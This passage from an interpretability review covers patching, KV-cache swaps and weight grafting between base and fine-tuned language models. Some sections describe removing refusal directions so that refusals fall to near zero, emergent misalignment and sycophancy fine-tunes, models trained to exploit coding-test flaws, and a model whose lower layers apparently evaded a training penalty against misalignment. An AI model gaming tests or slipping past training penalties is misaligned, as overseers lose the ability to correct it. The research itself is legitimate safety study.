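Leong and colleagues also patched each layer and template token separately. The strongest effects appeared before the last token, mainly in the middle layers. They then tested Gemma-2-2b-it with a harmful and a harmless request that both ended in a quotation mark, and the mark showed a similar middle-layer effect. This suggests that a token does not need to be a chat marker to carry the information, although the test used only one pair of requests.

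The study compares prompts inside tuned models, so it does not measure a change from the base model. A base model might also pass the topic of a request through the tokens that follow it. Minder and colleagues provide stronger evidence that tuning changed the template states. In an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, they replaced the chat model's states with the base model's.

### Causal tracing in base and tuned models

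Du and colleagues applied patching by layer and token to both base and tuned models. To study factual knowledge, they used pairs of true and false statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Each prompt began with four worked examples and asked whether the final statement was true. They kept only pairs with the same number of tokens and with the subject and object in the same positions, so they could average the results at each layer and token position.

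Within each model, the researchers patched one state at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, then measured the ratio of the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". In both base and tuned models, patches had a strong effect in three places: the subject, the object and the last token. The researchers rescaled each model's grid of results to values from 0 to 1 and compared the grids. The table shows the largest difference in any cell between Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version.

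| Statements | All tokens | Subject and object only |
|---|---|---|
| City and country | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| City and country, negated | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Larger than | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Smaller than | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spanish translation | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Spanish translation, negated | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Facts from tuning data | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In five of the seven sets, the largest difference was outside the subject and object, probably at the last token, the only other place where patching had a strong effect. Tuning may therefore have changed how the model turns a fact into an answer more than where it retrieves the fact.

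Du and colleagues conclude that tuning has little influence on where models store knowledge, and the correlations of 0.98 to above 0.99 between the grids support this for the broad pattern. But the rescaling makes the grids more likely to agree, because it divides the range of effects into 20 equal steps and sets the lower ten to zero, so the many cells with weak effects match automatically. A difference of 0.5 after rescaling corresponds to about a quarter of the original range, or more if one of the values was set to zero. The rescaling also removes any difference in the overall strength of the effects.

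Two models can also have similar grids without having interchangeable states. Du and colleagues found that patching states from the base model into the tuned one nearly always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. They conclude that the base model's representations of knowledge still work after tuning, and that tuning also adds new ones. Comparing the two models' grids would not have revealed this, because each grid shows only where a model is sensitive to its own states.

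The results for refusal were different. For each model, the researchers calculated refusal directions at every layer and several token positions, and kept the most effective one. They removed this direction from the tuned model's states and counted the model's refusals of harmful requests. In the table, −1 is the last token of the prompt and −4 is the fourth from the end.

| Model family | Layer chosen, base / tuned | Token chosen, base / tuned | Refusals before removal | After removing the tuned model's direction | After removing the base model's direction |
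|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 / 11 | −4 / −1 | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 / 23 | −1 / −1 | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 13 / 13 | −1 / −1 | 85% | 4% | 13% |

Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly to the tuned models. By contrast, truthfulness directions from the base model steered the tuned models about as well as the tuned models' own directions did.

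For Llama, the truthfulness and refusal comparisons differed partly in method. The researchers read the truthfulness direction at the last token of the input in every model. They read the refusal direction at different tokens, and gave the base model a simple "User" and "Assistant" format instead of the official chat template. A direction can change with the token, so token position and format could explain some of the low similarity between the base and tuned refusal directions.

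Gemma is stronger evidence for a real change. The researchers chose the last token in both the base and tuned models and used similar formats, yet the base model's direction still had little effect. In Qwen, removing the base model's direction worked almost as well as removing the tuned model's, but adding the base model's direction to harmless requests caused refusals only 27% of the time, against 68% for the tuned model's. The evidence supports a change in how models represent refusal, but the size of that change varies between model families.

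### What a layer-by-position grid reveals

In all three families, the chosen refusal layer was the same before and after tuning, but in Llama the chosen token moved from the fourth-last to the last. A map of the best refusal direction by layer alone would not show this shift. Including token position distinguishes a change of layer from a change of token, and makes it easier to see when a difference in prompt format might be responsible.

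A grid also separates the curves for the subject, the object and the last token, and can show information moving from one token to another, as it does with instructions.

Adding up the effects in a grid's cells does not give the effect of replacing all tokens at once. When Laubrock placed the question before the text and patched at layer 16, the effects of patching each part of the prompt separately did not add up to the effect of patching the whole prompt. If a change is spread over several tokens, every cell can look unimportant because the unpatched tokens still carry the original information.

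Patching by region gives less detail than patching every cell separately, but it is more practical, since patching every cell can take more than a thousand runs for a single prompt. Laubrock's design used 12 layers and five sets of tokens, one of them containing all positions, so it took 60 runs per prompt in each direction. That was enough to reveal the shift in OLMo 2 to the tokens after the text.

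## Swapping the prompt's states or the answer's states between models

Earlier tokens influence later ones through attention. At each attention layer, a model computes a query, a key and a value from every token's hidden state. Token $t$ compares its query $q_t$ with the key $k_j$ of each token up to and including itself, and takes a weighted sum of their values $v_j$:

$$a_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

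where $d$ is the length of a key. Software stores the keys and values of tokens that the model has already processed, so that it need not compute them again. This store is the KV cache. In a standard transformer it is the only route by which the hidden states of earlier tokens can affect later ones.

A researcher can have one model process the prompt and another write the answer using the first model's cached states. If a trained behaviour appears when the trained model only processes the prompt, it depends on how that model processed the prompt. If it appears when the trained model only writes the answer, it depends on the weights used to write the answer. This swap separates the effects of prompt positions from those of answer positions, but it covers all layers at once, so it can't show which layers matter.

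### Which behaviours move with the cache

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained 12 fine-tunes of each model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the study compares chat models with further fine-tunes of them rather than base models with their tuned versions.

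The fine-tunes fall into three groups. Conventions affect the form of an answer. Examples are always writing in German or without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks only for a number. Dispositions include sycophancy (here, endorsing a user's false claims) and emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in a narrow area leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Capabilities include extracting shipping records into a fixed format, turning sentences into labelled trees, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

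Loos and Eberle swapped the cache in both directions and at three levels of coverage. The source model supplies the cache, and the target model writes the answer.

| Coverage | Keys and values from the source | Keys and values from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt except its last token | All prompt tokens but the last | The last prompt token and the answer |
| Whole prompt | All prompt tokens | The answer |
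| All tokens | The prompt and the answer so far | None, once a token has been processed |

The target model always generates the next token. Even with whole-prompt coverage, the target itself processes the last prompt token to generate the first response token, and the source model's version of that prompt token enters the cache only afterward. The first two levels therefore give the same probabilities for the first response token. Any difference between them must come from later response tokens that attend to the last prompt token.

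| Group | Original model writes over the fine-tune's cache | Fine-tune writes over the original model's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Mostly appear, though lowercase on Qwen2.5 levels off at about 48% | Mostly vanish, except step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| Dispositions | Appear to a substantial degree with the whole prompt or all tokens | Mostly vanish, though sycophancy often needs wider coverage |
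| Capabilities | Mostly do not appear, except for some phonetic transcription | Mostly remain, except record extraction and sentence trees at full coverage |

After Qwen2.5 was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 7.2% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. When the original model wrote answers using the fine-tuned model's cache for all tokens, the rate was 4.8%, two thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate. That cache included the answer's tokens as well as the prompt's, so this result doesn't show that the whole effect came from the prompt.

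Giving the original model the fine-tune's cache tests whether that cache is sufficient for the behaviour, and giving the fine-tune the original model's cache tests whether its own cache is necessary. For German, the fine-tune's cache is both sufficient and necessary. For step-by-step reasoning on Llama, either the cache or the fine-tuned weights can produce the behaviour alone. Misalignment on the Qwen models requires both the cache and the fine-tuned weights when the swap leaves out the last prompt token.

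The groups probably differ because of what the original model could already do. Loos and Eberle note that an explicit instruction can produce all of the conventions, so the fine-tune's cache may act much like an instruction that isn't in the text. But the sentence trees use 117 intents and 77 slot labels that appear only in the training data. The original model has never learned these labels, and it still has to write them one token at a time with its own weights.

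Some of the loss in the capability group occurred because the hybrid model broke down. When the fine-tunes for sentence trees wrote over the original model's cache for all tokens, between 17% and 41% of their answers collapsed into repetition, depending on the model. Elsewhere, coherence scores stayed close to those of the unpatched models.

### Why a few template tokens matter so much

To see which tokens carry a behaviour, Loos and Eberle extended the swapped part of the cache one token at a time. Both models read an answer that the source had written, and the researchers scored the target's predictions with the first $k$ tokens swapped:

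$$s(k) = \frac{\bar D_{\text{original}}(k)}{\bar D_{\text{original}}(k) + \bar D_{\text{fine-tune}}(k)}$$

Each $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence from the target's predictions to the named model's predictions when that model uses its own cache. The score is 0 when the target predicts like the original model and 1 when it predicts like the fine-tuned model.

On Qwen2.5, the score rose quickly within the system prompt for several behaviours, including German, lowercase, and misalignment from financial and extreme-sports advice. It jumped at some template tokens and at the tokens of the name "Qwen". Extending the swap through the user's text mostly changed the score little. The template tokens after the user's text, especially the last, shifted the score further, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for dispositions. Qwen3.5 has no system prompt, and its score stayed between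 0.02 and 0.17 for conventions and dispositions until the swap reached the nine template tokens after the user's text.

The tokens at the jumps are identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning may write a behaviour into positions it sees repeatedly, and the gradient of a value matrix $W_V$ shows why this is plausible. If $h_{n,i}$ is the hidden state entering the layer at token $i$ of example $n$, and $g_{n,i}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's value vector, then

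$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_V} = \sum_n \sum_i g_{n,i}\, h_{n,i}^{\top}$$

Causal attention prevents tokens before the user's text from attending to it, so each of these tokens has the same hidden state $h_{n,i} = h_i$ in every example. The token's contribution to the update is then $(\sum_n g_{n,i})\,h_i^{\top}$. If all the examples call for the same change, such as answering in German, their gradients add up along a single input direction. User-text tokens have different hidden states in different examples, so they spread the update over many directions. The last template token is an intermediate case, because the token is the same in every example but its hidden state also contains information about the request.

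Loos and Eberle point to a related result in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), where restoring the original cache only at tokens before the user's query made misaligned fine-tunes aligned again. The cache at those tokens cannot contain information about the query, so its contribution must be the same for every request.

Fixed tokens alone do not explain the jumps, because Qwen3.5 also has fixed template tokens before the user's text, and swapping their states had little effect. The comparison with Qwen2.5 is imperfect because 24 of the 32 attention layers in Qwen3.5 use a form of linear attention that compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training fine-tunes that differ only in whether the system prompt is fixed or varied.

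The order of the sweep also affects the result, because swapping from left to right measures what each token adds after all earlier tokens have been swapped. If the system prompt alone can produce German, a later token that could do the same will appear to add nothing. On Qwen2.5, more of the shift came at the end of the prompt when the researchers put the original model's cache into the fine-tune. In this setup, the fine-tuned weights still process the later prompt tokens and may restore some of the behaviour there.

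### How the strength of training changes the result

Loos and Eberle used a fairly low learning rate of $10^{-5}$ in their main experiments. They then varied it for German on Qwen2.5, leaving the last prompt token out of the swap. With LoRA, the original model wrote German in 78 to 97% of answers when given the fine-tune's cache, at every learning rate up to $2 \times 10^{-4}$. But the fine-tune depended much less on its own cache at higher learning rates. When given the original model's cache, it wrote German in none of its answers after training at $10^{-5}$, 64% at $10^{-4}$ and 86% at $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

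Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, behaved like LoRA at a learning rate about eight times as high. When the fully fine-tuned model answered using the original model's cache of the prompt, it still wrote German in 60 to 62% of answers at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and in 97% at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. At the higher rate, the original model wrote German in only 21% of answers when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. The behaviour had largely moved from processing the prompt to writing the answer, although both fine-tunes had learned to answer in German.

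Whether a convention is "in the prompt states" therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the tokens. Misalignment depended less clearly on the recipe. When full fine-tunes at $10^{-5}$ used the original model's prompt cache, misalignment fell from 5–8% to at most 2%. It was also at most 1% when the original model used the fine-tune's prompt cache. This suggests that neither the prompt states nor the fine-tuned weights were enough alone.

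### Giving a pretrained model a tuned model's cache

In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) included a true base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, and gave it the cache of its post-trained version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The shared part of the prompt contained a long list of keys with their values and an instruction to return only the requested value. The base model then processed the question and wrote the answer with its own weights.

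With its own cache, the base model usually restated the question and scored 0%. With the tuned model's cache, it scored 91.15% when the shared part was 2,000 tokens long and 35.42% when it was 32,000 tokens long. The base model's weights could evidently look up a value once the prompt states were suitable, and it usually failed by answering in the wrong format. The result therefore fits the transfer of conventions, although looking up a value may seem to belong with the capabilities that did not move in the experiments by Loos and Eberle. Since the swapped text contained both the records and the instruction, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

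Loos and Eberle also describe an experiment in the opposite direction by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026). Reusing a base model's cache in its instruction-tuned version made most of the models tested more harmful, and reusing the values had a larger effect than reusing the keys. At least part of the safety behaviour in those models therefore depended on how tuning had changed the processing of earlier tokens.

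Swapping the whole cache does not show at which layers such changes begin. Tao and colleagues examined this for an update from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to a later version, with the later version generating text using the earlier version's cache. Attention at a given layer depends on the hidden states from the layer below and on that layer's own cache. They swapped these two inputs separately and then together. At layer 37, replacing only the local cache changed the attention output by 0.019, measured as squared error relative to the output's size. Replacing only the incoming states changed it by 0.473, and replacing both changed it by 0.530.

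Most of the difference at layer 37 therefore came from earlier layers. The incoming states also had the larger effect at the other two layers tested. Measuring the attention outputs of layer 37 would show a large change there, even though that layer's cached keys and values contributed little directly. In four cases where reuse had made a correct answer wrong, restoring the caches of layers 36 to 42 corrected one answer, while restoring those layers' attention outputs corrected all four.

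The range of layers also mattered in a swap between two personas within one model. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing keys and values only in layers 9 to 20 transferred the target persona's verbal markers without reducing the variety of words. Replacing them in all layers brought the hidden states closer to the target's but made the text more repetitive, so the closest match in hidden states did not give the best transfer of behaviour.

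### Patching the prompt or the answer at one layer

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, patched single layers at prompt and answer positions. They had trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give incorrect financial advice while penalizing changes in selected layer-20 features that they had linked to emergent misalignment. The penalty worked at first, but after two passes through the training data, one model again gave misaligned answers to about 32% of unrelated prompts. The patches tested whether the layers up to 20 had changed in ways that avoided the penalty or the layers above had compensated for it.

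In the prompt test, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden states for all prompt tokens with the original model's at a single layer, varying the layer between runs. The fine-tuned model then generated its answer without further changes. Replacing states below layer 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or above. In the answer test, they left the prompt's states alone and replaced the state of each generated token at layer 20. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals.

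Layer 20 therefore looks less important than earlier layers when the patch covers the prompt, but patching it over the answer removes the behaviour completely. The architecture may partly explain this. A prompt patch after layer $l$ changes the prompt's keys and values only in the layers above $l$. In this 32-layer model, a patch after layer 28 leaves the prompt's cache unchanged in the first 28 layers, and the answer still uses that cache. Late prompt patches can therefore have only a limited effect, whatever training changed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu treat the sweep as weak evidence that the lower layers matter.

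The answer patch is a stronger intervention than the prompt patch because the replacement state comes from the original model's own run over the whole text, so it includes what that model's first 20 layers gathered from the prompt. The result shows that layers 21 to 32 could not restore the misalignment alone, even though they could still attend to the fine-tune's prompt states. This supports the view that the lower layers had learned a way around the penalty, but it does not mean that misalignment begins in the answer. The answer test covered only layer 20, so it can't be compared with the prompt sweep layer by layer.

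Removing the behaviour also gives weaker evidence of its location than producing it does. Information from the prompt has to pass through the states of the answer tokens before it can affect most of the text, so interrupting this path at either place may stop the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu patched only from the original model into the fine-tune, which tests removal. Loos and Eberle transferred states in the opposite direction, which gives better evidence that prompt states can help cause misalignment, though they used fine-tunes without the penalty.

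Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two regions of the prompt in the same way in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained models under fixed system prompts to mention goblins or to exploit flaws in coding tests, then measured how far each behaviour spread to other system prompts. They restored the pre-fine-tuning states one layer at a time, either at the system prompt and user header or at the assistant header.

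Patching either region had the largest effect in the middle layers, but which region mattered more depended on how widely the behaviour had spread. When it stayed close to the training prompt, patching the system prompt and user header tended to remove more of it. When it spread widely, as with goblin mentions learned under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the assistant header removed more. All these tokens were identical across each model's training examples, so that alone does not determine which region carries a behaviour.

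The middle-layer peak is less informative about training than this contrast. Patches at prompt tokens tend to have small effects at both ends of the network, because an early patch leaves most of the fine-tuned layers able to rebuild the change, and a late one leaves most of the cache unchanged. We should therefore expect some peak in between, but the architecture does not predict that the balance between the two regions should vary with how widely a behaviour spreads.

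### Swapping weights at chosen tokens

A patched hidden state overwrites everything that earlier layers have added at that token. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by swapping weights instead of states. The model used fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens and pretrained weights at all others. Later tokens could then attend to the keys and values that the fine-tuned weights had produced at the chosen tokens.

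Four pretrained models were fine-tuned on invented facts about films, then tested on prompts that named one actor and required a co-star's name as the answer. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name and the last prompt token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere except those two positions gave accuracy near zero, close to that of the pretrained model. For some models and prompts, one of the two positions was enough.

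Nief and colleagues therefore describe two routes. The model can add the new fact while it processes the actor's name, or recall it at the last token. Recall at the last token involved attention and feed-forward networks in the final layers. Saying that fine-tuned facts are "in the late layers" would cover only this second route. The last token remained important in question prompts that did not end with a word such as "in" from "stars in", so its position mattered more than the word itself.

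These results concern facts, not alignment, but they help explain why capabilities transferred so poorly with the cache in Loos and Eberle's experiments. Fine-tuned weights can add something at prediction time that the prompt's cache does not contain.

### Crossing lower and upper layers

Zhou, who combined lower and upper layers from the base and tuned models in all four ways, also tested how far the result depends on position. Let $U$ stand for the hidden states that leave the lower layers, $L$ for the upper layers, and $Y(U,L)$ for the logit of the tuned model's preferred token minus that of the base model's at their first disagreement. The interaction is then

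$$C = \left[Y(U_{\text{tuned}}, L_{\text{tuned}}) - Y(U_{\text{tuned}}, L_{\text{base}})\right] - \left[Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{tuned}}) - Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{base}})\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of tuned upper layers after tuned lower layers, and the second is their effect after base lower layers. Averaged over the five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, these effects were +2.439 and +0.759, so $C = 2.439 - 0.759 = +1.680$. If the tuned upper layers had the same effect after either set of lower layers, $C$ would be zero.

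Zhou scored the models at positions where they disagree, which favours a large difference between them but does not guarantee a positive interaction. On a common set of 1,400 prompts, the interaction across seven tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from −0.54 for a mathematics model to +2.20 for the final version of Tulu, an instruction-tuned model.

Zhou then measured the interaction at other positions. At randomly chosen later disagreements, it was 56% as large as at the first disagreement. When Zhou took the two tokens on which the models would eventually disagree and scored them at a position before the disagreement, only 3% of the interaction remained. The effect thus appears where the models disagree and is not a standing preference for certain words. Base and aligned models agree on the top token at most positions, so an average over the whole answer would probably be much smaller.

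The effect continues past a single token. For four tuned versions of Llama, Zhou compared the probabilities of short continuations written by the tuned and base models. Among continuations with eight tokens after the first, the interaction was +1.17 for the first token and +2.71 for the whole continuation. The eight later tokens added about 0.19 each on average, far less than the first. Next-token KL divergence is similarly concentrated in early tokens, although the continuations here start where the models disagree, which may not be the start of the answer.

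Moving the boundary between lower and upper layers changed the size of the interaction but not its sign.

| Boundary, as a share of depth | Average interaction | Range over the five families |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +1.667 | +0.393 to +3.153 |
| 50% | +1.795 | +0.788 to +3.070 |
| 60% | +1.692 | +0.538 to +3.161 |
| 70% | +1.418 | +0.886 to +2.129 |
| 80% | +1.146 | +0.624 to +1.712 |
| 90% | +0.843 | +0.376 to +1.473 |
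| Final block only | +0.340 | +0.154 to +0.538 |

The highest average is at 50%, but its confidence interval overlaps those at 40% and 60%, so the table does not identify a single layer. The decline towards the top is expected, since later boundaries leave fewer upper layers to exchange. The sweep supports the claim that tuned upper layers work better with tuned lower layers at any boundary in this range.

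### How the effect depends on the prompts

The same comparison can give very different results on prompts about different subjects. Zhou continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical text, which lowered its prediction loss on new biomedical text by 4.81%. The interaction was +0.018 on the common prompts and +0.283, about 16 times as large, on biomedical prompts. Someone who tested only general prompts could have concluded that this training created almost no dependence between lower and upper layers.

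Matching the prompts to the training does not always reveal a larger effect. A model trained further on code had an interaction of −0.002 on the common prompts and +0.027 on code prompts. The biomedical comparison changes the tokens Zhou scores as well as the subject, because the two models first disagree at different tokens in different texts. The change from +0.018 to +0.283 therefore combines the effects of the prompts and the scored tokens.

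Zhou trained pairs of LoRA fine-tunes to give identical responses in four formats. One model in each pair received an ordinary instruction, such as a request for JSON, and the other received a meaningless code that stood for the same format. Replacing the instruction with the code raised the interaction by 5.56 on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B, with increases ranging from 2.09 to 9.50 across the six paired training runs. The way a prompt asks for an answer can therefore change how the computation is split between lower and upper layers, even when the answer is the same.

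Prompt length also matters, at least for cache swaps. Tao and colleagues measured how much the earlier DeepSeek version's cache changed the later version's predictions, on a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 100. With a shared text of 512 tokens, the average change was 2.87 for looking up values and 3.04 for continuing web text. At 32,000 tokens, it was 30.62 for looking up values but only 3.51 for continuing web text. The models and the type of swap were the same throughout, so a single number or prompt length would not describe how much the cache matters.

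Zhou's interaction is good evidence that an effect of depth can persist when the position changes. For the five instruction-tuned pairs, its sign does not depend on one choice of cut, and it remains at later disagreements. Its size varies much more, and in the biomedical model even its apparent presence depended on the prompts. Because Zhou exchanged the states of all tokens and used prompts without a chat template, the experiments leave open how much of the tuned lower layers' contribution would come from template tokens in an ordinary chat.
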